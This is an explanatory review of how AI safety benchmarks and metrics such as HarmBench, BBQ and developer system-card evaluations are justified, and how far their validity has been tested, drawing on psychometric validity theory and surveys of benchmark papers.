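# How AI safety studies justify their benchmarks and metrics, and whether those measures were validated

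## What it means to validate a safety measure

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items, usually written prompts, with a rule for scoring an AI system's answers. HarmBench consists of requests that a model should refuse, BBQ is meant to measure social bias, and TruthfulQA is meant to measure how often a model repeats common falsehoods. Researchers cite benchmark scores as evidence that a model is safe, or that a new training technique makes it safer. The scores also appear in procurement guidelines and in the documentation that developers publish with new models. These uses all treat a score as a measure of a property that nobody can observe directly. Validating the measure means finding out whether that interpretation is justified. Psychologists and educational testers have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

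A construct is the property that a score should reflect, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. A metric is the rule that turns scored answers into a number, such as the share of harmful requests that a model declines (its refusal rate). A judge decides whether an answer counts as safe or unsafe, and may be a person, a program or another language model. One benchmark can yield quite different numbers with different prompts, settings or judges, so it helps to reserve the word "measure" for a benchmark and metric together with the prompts, settings and judge actually used.

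### From an idea to a refusal rate

A developer's claim that "this model refuses harmful requests" is too loose to test, because people disagree about what is harmful and what counts as refusing. Political scientists have the same problem with democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, helped them separate disputes about a concept from disputes about its measurement, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted their scheme to generative AI. The scheme starts from a "background concept", which is all the meanings that people attach to a term. The researcher narrows this to a "systematized concept", an explicit definition that names the observable things to count. Only then does the researcher develop instruments (annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules) and use them to produce measurements.

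Wallach and colleagues apply the scheme to text that demeans social groups. They choose particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. The measurement is the number of times these patterns occur in a model's output. This separates objections to the concept, such as that the list of patterns is wrong, from objections to the instrument, such as that the annotators miscounted. They argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a loose idea to an instrument, which makes it hard to know exactly what the numbers measure.

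One well-documented case concerns refusal. HELM Safety is a public leaderboard that runs language models through five benchmarks, including HarmBench. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined its HarmBench scores in detail in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They took the construct to be a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating prompts, but they call this their own hypothesis because the leaderboard's developers never explicitly defined such a construct.

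The first step in turning the concept into a score is a set of 400 prompts. About half are direct harmful requests, a quarter embed the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Using them assumes that they represent the harmful requests people might make, and that reproducing copyrighted text is a relevant kind of harm. HELM Safety then uses two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, to rate every answer on a five-point scale, which assumes that their ratings agree with those a careful person would give.

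The leaderboard then averages the ratings to produce a score. For their own analysis, Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it the top rating, and the 81 models in the pool passed 67 per cent of the time. A more lenient threshold would have given the same figure or a higher one. Both procedures also give every prompt equal weight, so a prompt asking for a page of copyrighted prose counts as much as one asking for instructions for a chemical weapon.

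The final step is the claim that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. Stewart and colleagues call the assumption that connects the data (passes and fails) to the claim the warrant. Here, the warrant is that a single tendency to refuse underlies the answers to all the prompts. They consider it the fragile part of the argument, and found evidence against it in their statistical tests. A developer who also claims that the model will refuse harmful requests from customers further assumes that behaviour on the test carries over to use.

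### Reliability, validity and two ways to go wrong

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. It is worth having, but it provides little evidence that the assumptions above hold. For example, two judge models that always mistake a rambling non-answer for a refusal will produce the same wrong refusal rate every time.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a statement about the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it in nearly the same terms for language-model benchmarks. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two general threats to it. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out important parts of the construct. A benchmark of single prompts, for example, misses failures that appear only after a user keeps pressing the model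 over a long conversation. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ because of something other than the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers do badly on it.

Safety tests can have the opposite problem, which Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness. A weak model may fail to follow a long, contrived scenario and produce nothing usable. If the judge marks every unusable answer as safe, the model's score will overstate how cautious it is.

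### Valid for what?

Messick held that validity is a property of what a test's scores mean, not of the test itself, because scores depend on who takes the test and in what setting as well as on the items. On this view, it is not enough to say that a benchmark "has been validated". Even in fields with long experience of testing, not everyone has understood this. *The argument-based approach to validity* (Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) still had to tell health researchers that the phrase "valid measure" is a mistake.

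In HELM Safety, for example, three of the other datasets contain prompts that a model should refuse, and the models in the pool pass each one between 92 and 94 per cent of the time on average. These datasets therefore barely distinguish current models from one another, though Stewart and colleagues allow that the same prompts may still measure refusal among weaker models.

The interpretation of a score can also change. The blog post that accompanies the leaderboard describes HarmBench as a measure of how well jailbreaking techniques get a model past its safety training. A reader who treats the HarmBench score as a trait of the model is interpreting it differently, and evidence for the first interpretation does not automatically support the second. The educational measurement theorist Michael Kane points out that validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it. For example,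 a refusal rate might rank models correctly and still be a poor basis for deciding whether to put one of them in a counselling app. For such reasons, Wallach and colleagues want researchers to re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

### Kinds of evidence

Testing theorists have given the kinds of validity evidence a confusing number of names. Six kinds matter most for safety measures.

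Content coverage is whether a measure's items represent the construct. In the example of demeaning text, a colleague might notice that the list of patterns contains no slurs, or a disabled reader might point out that it omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the risks they address and found that 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers. High scores on those 170 are weak evidence of safety in general.

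To test a judge model, a researcher can have people label a sample of answers as refusals or compliance and compare their labels with the judge's. The value of this test depends heavily on who the people are and what the researcher tells them. Crowdworkers helped build StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, and Wallach and colleagues note that without a precise definition of a stereotype, these workers had to rely on their own. Some may have counted a factually true generalization about a group as a stereotype, while others did not. When people label by different definitions, a judge's agreement with their labels does not show that it applies a consistent one.

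A measure should also agree with other measures of the same thing. Theorists call this agreement convergent evidence. For example, researchers could compare human counts of demeaning patterns with the output of a classifier trained to find the same patterns. If the two differ, at least one measure is faulty. A comparison with a measure of stereotyping is harder to interpret, because a difference could come from a faulty measure or from the measures' different definitions.

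Discriminant evidence shows that scores separate the intended construct from other things. For example, text can be hostile without demeaning any group, so if scores for demeaning text rise and fall exactly with scores for hostility, the measure is probably capturing hostility instead. But demeaning text is often hostile, so the two scores should be somewhat related, and a complete lack of relation would also be suspicious.

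Evidence of validity can also come from checking whether scores differ between groups that ought to differ. Messick thought such studies, including studies of what happens after an experimental treatment, were probably more illuminating than the usual tables of correlations. For refusal, the obvious experiment is to compare a model's refusal rate before and after its developer trains it to decline harmful requests. If the training demonstrably worked but the measured rate stays flat, the measure has failed to detect the change it was supposed to detect.

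The last kind of validation checks whether a measure predicts behaviour outside the test. If such measures are valid, outputs that score high for demeaning text should draw more complaints from users, and models with high refusal rates should give less help to people who try to misuse them. Researchers cannot assume this, and Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

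### Must the construct exist?

Theorists mostly agree on this list but disagree about what the evidence is supposed to establish, and that disagreement affects which tests a researcher would run first.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. On their account, nothing else is required, and correlations with other measures are irrelevant. Suppose, hypothetically, that the companies that train hardest for refusal also build the most capable models. Across models, scores on an arithmetic test would then correlate with the tendency to refuse, even though that tendency doesn't affect the scores. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores. For HarmBench, that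 means finding out whether a model declines because it registers the harmful purpose, because an alarming word triggers a stock reply, or because it lost track of the scenario. Stewart and colleagues adopted this account for their audit and considered refusal a good candidate for a real attribute, since an identifiable training process produces it.

Messick and Kane emphasise argument in validation. Messick defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. It is a matter of degree (Messick, 1990, in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*), and new findings can raise or lower it. No single kind of evidence is compulsory, so a researcher who cannot get one kind may rely more on others, provided that the combined evidence makes a compelling case.

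Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, worried that validators could pick whichever kind of evidence was easiest to collect and treat it as the full answer. The literature of the time explained at length how to collect each kind but said little about which to collect. Kane proposed writing down the "interpretive argument", every inference and assumption between the score and the conclusion, and then building a second argument to evaluate the first, with the effort going to the most doubtful assumptions. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013), the chain runs from the test responses to interpretations and uses. For a refusal rate, it would run roughly from the judge's ratings to the rate on similar prompts, then to behaviour with real users, and finally to a decision to release.

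*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applied this method to machine learning. One of its cases is ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet using the original collection procedure, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new images, but their ranking held. The benchmark therefore supports claims about which model is better, but not claims about absolute error rates. A refusal benchmark could have the same limitation, supporting the claim that model A refuses more than model B but not the claim that A refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests.

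Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary, the first about what validity is and the second about how to establish it. That seems right for many cases, though not for composite scores. HELM Safety averages results on quite different behaviours into a single number. On the account of Borsboom and colleagues, the average measures an attribute only if one attribute drives all of its components, which is doubtful. On Kane's account, the average could still serve someone who wants a rough overall ranking and can defend the weights. Stewart and colleagues concede that such a ranking is enough for some purposes, but it cannot show that one model is safer than another in any particular respect. Which account to apply should probably depend on the wording of the claim. An author who writes that a model has a stronger tendency to refuse is claiming that such a tendency exists,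 and should give evidence for it.

### Why safety is harder to define than most capabilities

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, marks an answer correct if it matches the number in the answer key. Wallach and colleagues point out that people disagree about what "mathematical reasoning" is, so capabilities can also be hard to define, but hardly anyone disputes the answers in the key. In a safety benchmark, the key is itself a judgement about what a model ought to do.

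Yu and colleagues express this by calling safety benchmarks normative. GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 in coherence and knowledge, but it may be less safe, because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. The same chemistry knowledge can help a student or a poisoner, so a transcript alone may not show whether an answer did harm. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and found that alignment benchmarks are often meant to measure properties whose definitions are disputed, such as "harmlessness".

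A measure that is acceptable in one context can be harmful in another. Wallach and colleagues imagine a company that uses its measure of demeaning text to suppress such text. The filter might then block answers to members of the demeaned groups who ask for help writing about their own experiences. More annotators or a better classifier would not solve this problem, because the disagreement is over what should count as harm and to whom. Someone has to choose a definition and defend it before the measure can be tested statistically.

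## Which measures safety papers choose and what reasons they give

Researchers who introduce a safety benchmark usually explain what they want it to measure and how they wrote the items, but those who adopt it later can just cite it. When authors give reasons for choosing a measure, these range from convenience to statistical tests, and only some bear on whether the score means what the authors think it means.

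### Choices up to 2024

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic review of open text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. It covers 144 datasets from June 2018 to December 2024: 44 that the reviewers already knew, 51 collected from other researchers, and 49 found by following references. Only nine appeared in 2020 or earlier, while 59 appeared in 2024. By the end of that year, researchers choosing a safety measure had many options, at least in English.

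To find out which datasets developers used, the reviewers took the top 50 models as of July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. These models came from 29 releases. Developers published at least one quantitative safety result for 16 of the releases and none for the other 13, which included GPT-4o, the strongest model on the list.

Across all 29 releases, developers used only 14 open datasets, and six of those only once. TruthfulQA appeared in eight releases and BBQ in six. The next three, AnthropicRedTeam, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, appeared in three each. All five date from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the datasets in the review came out in 2023 or later. Röttger and colleagues object to ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts because both datasets require a model to continue a piece of text, which is not how people use a chatbot. They do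 not treat age as a fault in itself. They also note that developers often presented TruthfulQA as a test of capability, so developers did not agree on how to interpret even the most popular dataset.

Of the 16 model releases with safety results, 11 evaluated safety at least partly on undisclosed proprietary data, and three of those (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) used only such data. The people who assemble benchmark suites also did not agree on a core set of datasets. Nine popular suites used 26 open safety datasets between them, and 17 of the 26 appeared in only one suite.

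Researchers also reuse older items when they make new datasets. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 (57.6 per cent) took some or all of their items from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 (23.3 per cent) in 2023. Röttger and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the field is maturing. They may be right, but reuse also means that results on differently named datasets may not be independent. QHarm, for example, consists entirely of prompts from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, so any flaw in the original prompts affects results on both.

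### System cards in 2025 and 2026

The main place to see these choices is now the system card or model card that a developer publishes with a new model. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. An appendix lists which of these benchmarks developers reported for 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026.

BBQ appears in three of the releases. OpenAI reported it as the only bias benchmark for GPT-5, as did Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported BBQ and one other bias benchmark. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The other seven releases have no safety benchmark from the list, though five have a version of MMLU, a general knowledge exam. TruthfulQA was among the 56 benchmarks,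 but no developer reported it for any of the 11 releases. The two samples differ, so the comparison with 2024 is rough, but developers seem to have stopped using TruthfulQA and kept using BBQ.

The list covers only those 56 benchmarks, so a blank does not mean the developer skipped safety testing. Its entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro contains only MMLU, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) includes results from five automated safety evaluations, all of them the company's own. Other developers also rely heavily on tests they built themselves. The table below gives examples from that card and three others: xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of one model.

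| Developer | Measure | Origin | Justification in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Refusal of requests for help with serious crimes | In-house | Use in the Grok 4 card; link to the company's safety policy |
| Google DeepMind | Text, multilingual and image safety | In-house | A one-line description of each test |
| OpenAI | Production Benchmarks | In-house | Saturation of earlier tests; prompts based on real conversations |
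| OpenAI | HealthBench Professional | Public | Better prediction of other evaluations |
| Anthropic | Single-turn harmful and benign requests | In-house | Coverage of 16 policy areas in seven languages |
| Anthropic | Multi-turn conversations | In-house | Scenarios by internal policy experts |
| Anthropic | BBQ | Public | Use with past models; status as a standard test |

Developers have good reasons to build their own tests. Models now use external tools and carry out tasks with many steps, and single questions test these abilities poorly, according to a November 2026 article in Business Standard. A company can also run its own tests throughout training and fix the problems it finds before release.

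In-house tests give outsiders less to check. Google DeepMind reports its safety results only as changes from the previous model, such as 0.10 per cent for text safety, so a reader cannot tell whether the model breaks the policy on one prompt in a hundred or one in five. Developers can still publish their in-house tests, as Anthropic did when it open-sourced its measure of political even-handedness, which consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political viewpoints.

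### The reasons that authors state

The passages below show what each kind of reason looks like in practice. They do not show how common each kind is.

The easiest reason to give for choosing a measure is that it has been used before. BBQ tests for bias with questions such as which of two book-club organisers, one aged 78 and the other 22, was forgetful, sometimes without giving enough information to answer. Anthropic introduces its BBQ results with "As with past models" and calls BBQ "a standard benchmark-based bias evaluation". Its earlier card, from June 2026, also included BBQ and the same families of in-house tests. xAI writes, "We reuse our standard refusal evaluation first introduced in our Grok 4 model card". BBQ is standard in the sense that many developers use it, whereas xAI's evaluation is standard only within xAI. Neither kind of prior use shows whether the scores track bias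 or refusal.

A better reason to keep an old measure is that it allows comparison with earlier results. OpenAI prints scores for earlier models next to those for GPT-6 Astra "to shed light on relative performance". But it warns that scores from its previous cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Google DeepMind gives a similar warning. Anthropic changed its BBQ infrastructure before the September release, which slightly shifted the scores of its older models.

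In practice, scores can be compared safely only within a single card, where the developer has scored old and new models in the same way. This makes comparability a weaker reason for a developer to keep a particular benchmark, since it could run its old models on a new one. Comparability is a stronger reason for outside researchers, who may not be able to run the older models at all.

Some authors choose benchmarks based on availability and the resources they require, and Desai and colleagues are unusually explicit about this. They wanted wide coverage of safety and capability concepts, but they excluded benchmarks that required human scoring or lacked public data. They also excluded benchmarks with more than one turn of conversation "to limit computational needs". These choices are reasonable for a study with 53 models, and Desai and colleagues do not present them as evidence of validity.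 However, their results provide little evidence about long conversations.

Coverage of a policy or list of risks comes closer to validity evidence. xAI's refusal evaluation covers "serious crimes which are prohibited by our safety policy", and Anthropic's single-turn prompts span 16 policy areas. Such a list lets a developer see where a model fails. When tested without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 96.34 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs.

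Coverage shows that the prompts match the policy, but not that the policy includes the harms that matter or that the judge scores the answers correctly. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative. Many of the failed answers discouraged drug use but included some procedural detail, such as how to make an injection safer, so the remaining 5.33 per cent is not a simple count of cases in which the model helped someone do harm.

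Anthropic relies on experts to design its multi-turn tests. Its "internal policy experts write a specification describing the persona, objectives, and tactics" of a simulated user, and another Claude model then writes the user's messages. The experts' knowledge supports the choice of scenarios, but it does not guarantee that the simulated user behaves like a real one. The number of scenarios can also be small. The new test of influence operations has 160 conversations, ten from each of 16 scenarios, so they are less varied than conversations from 160 different scenarios would be.

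Many papers justify their measures by apparent relevance, which psychologists call face validity. HarmBench, in a passage that Desai and colleagues quote, says it chose behaviours that "most reasonable people would not want a publicly available LLM to exhibit". This is plausible for most of the prompts, but it is a judgement about the requests and doesn't establish what the answers to them measure.

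OpenAI can make a stronger claim of relevance for its Production Benchmarks because their conversations are "representative of challenging examples from production data". However, it built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not estimate how often a model fails in use. OpenAI itself cautions that the rates do not represent average traffic.

Agreement with human raters would be more direct evidence about the judge. Google DeepMind provides something close to this. Its staff reviewed content that the automated evaluations had flagged, and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. Such a review can uncover false alarms, but not harmful answers that the judge passed as safe. Google DeepMind also gives no rate of agreement. The paper on WildGuardTest, another benchmark in the sample of Desai and colleagues,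 describes it as "human-annotated", which means that people supplied the labels but doesn't show how often they agreed.

A few passages report tests of validity. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, over the older HealthBench because improvements on it were "much more predictive of improvements in other held-out evaluations". This is the right kind of reason, but OpenAI gives no figures, and the claim is about predicting performance on other tests, not patients' health.

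OpenAI also corrects for answer length, a known source of error in these scores. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the scoring criteria, so on HealthBench Professional it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. In Messick's terms, the correction removes some construct-irrelevant variance.

Anthropic checked its measure of political even-handedness by comparing its own model's grades with another company's. The blog post that introduced the measure, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), used a Claude model as the judge. For the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic's researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, for "additional validity of the automated Claude graders". The two judges differed most over answers from Llama 4. When the researchers read those answers, they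 found that GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for even-handedness to replies that sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

Some authors give no reason for their choice. In one model card, Google DeepMind describes its main text test as "Automated content safety evaluation measuring safety policies" but doesn't explain why it chose the test. For its general approach to evaluation, it refers readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro card. The Gemini 3 Flash card has the same description of the test. Neither card reports any validation alongside the score, though Google DeepMind may have validated the test without reporting it there.

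When developers drop a measure, they usually cite saturation, meaning that recent models all score near the maximum. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks because its earlier tests had become "relatively saturated", and it retired two tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) for the same reason. Saturation does not show that the old test was invalid or that a harder replacement is valid.

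Developers sometimes keep reporting results after models reach near-perfect scores. Anthropic still reports results on BBQ's ambiguous questions, although four recent Claude models scored between 98.6 and 100 per cent on them. The models' scores differ more on the questions that do contain an answer, ranging from 72.4 to 89.9 per cent. But Desai and colleagues suspect that BBQ accuracy reflects reasoning more than bias, so these differences may not be about bias.

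### Incentives behind the choices

Prior use is a weak reason by itself for choosing a benchmark, but researchers have practical motives for relying on it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) says that machine-learning researchers can expect peer reviewers to complain that "the method was not evaluated on X or Y dataset", and that they respond by moving towards safe choices. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They argue that the field may adopt a benchmark regardless of its quality or even what it truly measures.

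Their account of reviewers draws on experience rather than a survey, and it concerns machine learning in general. It probably applies to academic safety research too, since similar conferences publish much of it. An author who doubts that BBQ measures bias may still include a BBQ score because reviewers might ask why it was missing.

The need for baselines adds to the pressure to reuse existing benchmarks. A researcher who claims that a new training method makes models safer has to compare it with existing methods, which have published scores only on the benchmarks their developers used. On any other benchmark, the researcher has to run those methods too, which costs money, and the developers may object that the researcher ran their method badly. Dehghani and colleagues add that a completely new approach at first struggles against established ones that researchers have carefully tuned to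 a benchmark.

A new measure also takes more work to justify. Anthropic's September 2026 card includes BBQ and the even-handedness measure in the same section. It justifies BBQ only by referring to past models and calling the benchmark "standard". For the even-handedness measure, the company had written a blog post about the behaviour it wanted and an appendix comparing judges. The newer measure therefore had more published evidence about its judge, which Anthropic provided because the measure was not yet established.

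Researchers may get little credit for building a better test of the kind of bias that BBQ targets. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined 200 papers from leading computer vision and language-processing conferences. They noted that few had a new dataset for an existing task as their sole contribution, and guessed that reviewers prefer a new model, task or metric.

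Safety researchers may be more open to new datasets, given that 59 came out in 2024. But few of the datasets in the SafetyPrompts review were used in model releases. Publishing a benchmark may well help a researcher's career, while switching to someone else's unfamiliar benchmark mostly creates work.

Companies do not need a conference reviewer's approval to publish a system card, so their incentives differ. They choose the tests, run most of them and decide which results to print, so they can easily favour flattering measures. But the recent cards are not simply flattering. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from cases that its own models had handled badly, and Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessors on single-turn harmful requests. Companies also have reason to find faults before their customers do, which gives them a motive to check internally whether a test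 works, but not necessarily to publish what they learn.

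## How often benchmark papers offer validity evidence

The paper that introduces a benchmark is the natural place to look for evidence that it works, because its authors wrote or chose the items and had to persuade reviewers that the scores were meaningful. Several teams have surveyed large numbers of these papers. In the largest survey, about half of the papers addressed validity, but the coders accepted an argument as evidence and often disagreed about whether a paper had made one.

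### Evidence in 445 benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen the titles and abstracts and remove articles that did not mainly present a new benchmark for text or images. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522 articles, kept 445, and answered a long list of questions about each one's definitions, items, scoring and claims.

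The coders recorded evidence of construct validity in 53.4 per cent of the articles. They had to judge whether the authors "directly address the question of construct validity for their benchmark", and a reasoned argument was enough. One accepted article used real programming tasks so that the problems would reflect actual coding. In another, the authors suggested that their design better captured what users intend.

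Arguments like these are legitimate evidence about a benchmark's content, but they can't show whether scores rise and fall with the property.

Other codebook questions come closer to covering actual tests. Of the articles, 35.2 per cent compared their results with results on other benchmarks of similar properties (a literature review did not count), and 32.4 per cent reported how well people did on the same task.

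Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2 per cent of the articles included a comparison with a more realistic setting, but this figure seems to combine two groups. The codebook lists 119 benchmarks that coders considered realistic in themselves, and only 23 whose authors compared the scores with results from a more realistic setting. An example would be comparing a model's score on medical exam questions with how well it supports doctors in practice. Those 23 are about 5 per cent of the total, which is probably the more important figure for safety because people who cite a refusal rate usually want to know how the model will behave outside the test.

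Most of the articles (78.2 per cent) defined the property they set out to measure, and the coders classed 47.8 per cent of those definitions as contested. "Contested" means that the property has many possible definitions or no clear one, so a paper could define "harmlessness" carefully and still fall into this group. Including articles that gave no definition, the coders classed 225 properties as contested and 203 as having a widely agreed definition.

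Only 16.0 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These statistics are evidence of reliability more than validity, but a validity argument often depends on them. If two models differ by two points and nobody has worked out how much scores vary by chance, the difference can't show that the benchmark separates safer models from less safe ones.

Coders judged that authors' claims were consistent with the scope of their own definitions in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. So authors rarely claimed to have measured more than they had defined, although their scores may still have been poor evidence for what they did claim.

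### How far the coders agreed

Two experts independently coded a random sample of 46 articles. Across 30 questions, they gave the same answer 68.1 per cent of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.524. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is complete agreement. Bean and colleagues call their result moderate consistency.

The average includes some easy questions, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available (kappa = 0.939). Agreement was lower on most of the questions that matter here.

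| Question | Result in the full review | Coders agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the authors assess their benchmark's validity? | 53.4% yes | 54% | 0.305 |
| Do they define the property? | 78.2% yes | 54% | 0.073 |
| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of definitions | 49% | 0.317 |
| Do they compare results with similar benchmarks? | 35.2% yes | 61% | 0.220 |
| Do they compare results with a realistic setting? | 31.2%, including benchmarks realistic in themselves | 59% | 0.447 |
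| Do they report human performance? | 32.4% yes | 80% | 0.610 |
| Do the claims fit the definition? | 96% yes | 93% | 0.854 |

The two coders agreed on whether validity had been assessed in little more than half of the articles. On the yes-or-no question of whether an article defined the property at all, they agreed barely more often than if they had answered at random.

Disagreement of this kind doesn't necessarily bias the totals, since overly generous and overly strict codings may offset each other. But a single expert coded most of the articles, and a group with a stricter idea of what counts as addressing validity could have reached a noticeably lower figure. The 53.4 per cent is therefore only precise enough to support a claim of about half.

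### Safety benchmarks in particular

Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1 per cent of the sample, or about 36 articles. Bean and colleagues do not report a separate rate of validity evidence for them, but their released dataset records each benchmark's category and the answer to the validity question, so a reader could compute a rough rate. If half of the 36 articles offered evidence, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way, not counting disagreement between coders.

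The sample also leaves out many measures that safety researchers use. Bean and colleagues note that a review of conference papers misses benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that 36 per cent exist only as preprints. One of these is AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, which has more than 2,600 citations.

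Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, including preprints as well as conference papers. Their search terms covered safety, alignment, fairness, privacy and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). They coded the benchmarks in batches and stopped finding new patterns at about 160, but continued to 210 to make sure.

This stopping rule is a sensible way to find the range of practices in a field, but it isn't designed to estimate how common each one is. Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as indicative trends. A second author checked each coding assignment and the team settled disagreements by discussion, but their description of the process includes no agreement rate to compare with the kappas above.

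Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 79 (38 per cent) explicitly based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, an external regulation or a societal standard. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels, drawing on earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The other 22 relied on their developers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

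Most of their other counts describe the benchmarks' design. For 166 benchmarks (79 per cent), the main or only metric was a binary proportion, such as the share of answers that a judge marked harmful. And 143 (68 per cent) relied on exchanges in which the model answers a single prompt.

Whether these designs are faults depends on the claim a paper makes. A pass rate is a reasonable way to report how often a model complies with a set of requests, but it can't support a claim about total harm because it weights mild and severe failures equally. Similarly, a single-turn test may be adequate evidence about a model's first reply.

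Yu and colleagues found some acknowledgement of uncertainty, typically a disclaimer, in 94 per cent of the benchmarks, but found a statement of which risks were not covered in only 34 per cent. The 94 per cent does not conflict with the 16.0 per cent in the broader review, because a sentence admitting that a judge may err meets Yu and colleagues' criterion but not the broader review's.

### Grounding a definition and testing a score

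The 38 per cent is the closest of these figures to a rate of validity evidence, but grounding a definition is weaker evidence than testing a score. In the scheme that Wallach and colleagues adapted from political science, grounding helps turn a loose idea into an explicit definition. An error in the items, the judge or the scoring rule will still distort the score, even if the definition comes from a respected source.

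Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark to illustrate their recommendations. It tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems, and it shows how much designers must still decide when they base a benchmark on an established assessment. They took its four severity levels, numbered 0 to 3, from an established assessment of children's and adolescents' needs. That assessment ranks the levels but doesn't quantify the differences between them, so they used expert opinion to assign weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Different experts might have chosen different weights and so changed the results.

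A language model rated the quality of the responses on a published scale for judging the competence of therapists who treat young people. Its ratings matched an expert's exactly on 77 per cent of 30 sampled items, and differed mainly where the expert had inferred a meaning beyond the explicit wording. That is a serious limitation in a test that includes teenagers who disclose their problems indirectly. The researchers found it only by comparing the ratings, because the published scale could not have revealed it. Thirty items is also a small sample, so the true rate of agreement could be well above or below 77 per cent.

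Grounding can also mislead because an established standard may be the wrong one for the purpose. A list of prohibited content from a company's usage policy reflects the company's legal and commercial worries as well as the harms its users face. Yu and colleagues would still count a benchmark based on that list as grounded. They would count a benchmark whose authors invented their own definition as ungrounded, even if the authors showed that its scores predict complaints from users, which would be better evidence of validity than a basis in the policy.

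Yu and colleagues want safety benchmarks to have reference points as well as borrowed definitions. They give the example of temperatures, which can be compared because their scales are tied to physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. The 210 benchmarks generally lack such reference points, but Yu and colleagues name MEDFAIR as a notable exception because it linked fairness metrics to established measures of clinical performance. They also work out how refusal rates might translate into exposure in real use.

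### Earlier reviews of bias tests

Researchers had found similar problems in bias tests some years before these larger reviews. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four benchmarks made up of pairs of contrasting sentences, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. A model's behaviour on the pairs is supposed to show how far it has absorbed a stereotype. The reviewers looked at what each benchmark's creators meant by a stereotype and how the sentences put that meaning into practice. They found that the creators often had not said clearly what they were measuring, and that the pairs contained ambiguities and unstated assumptions.

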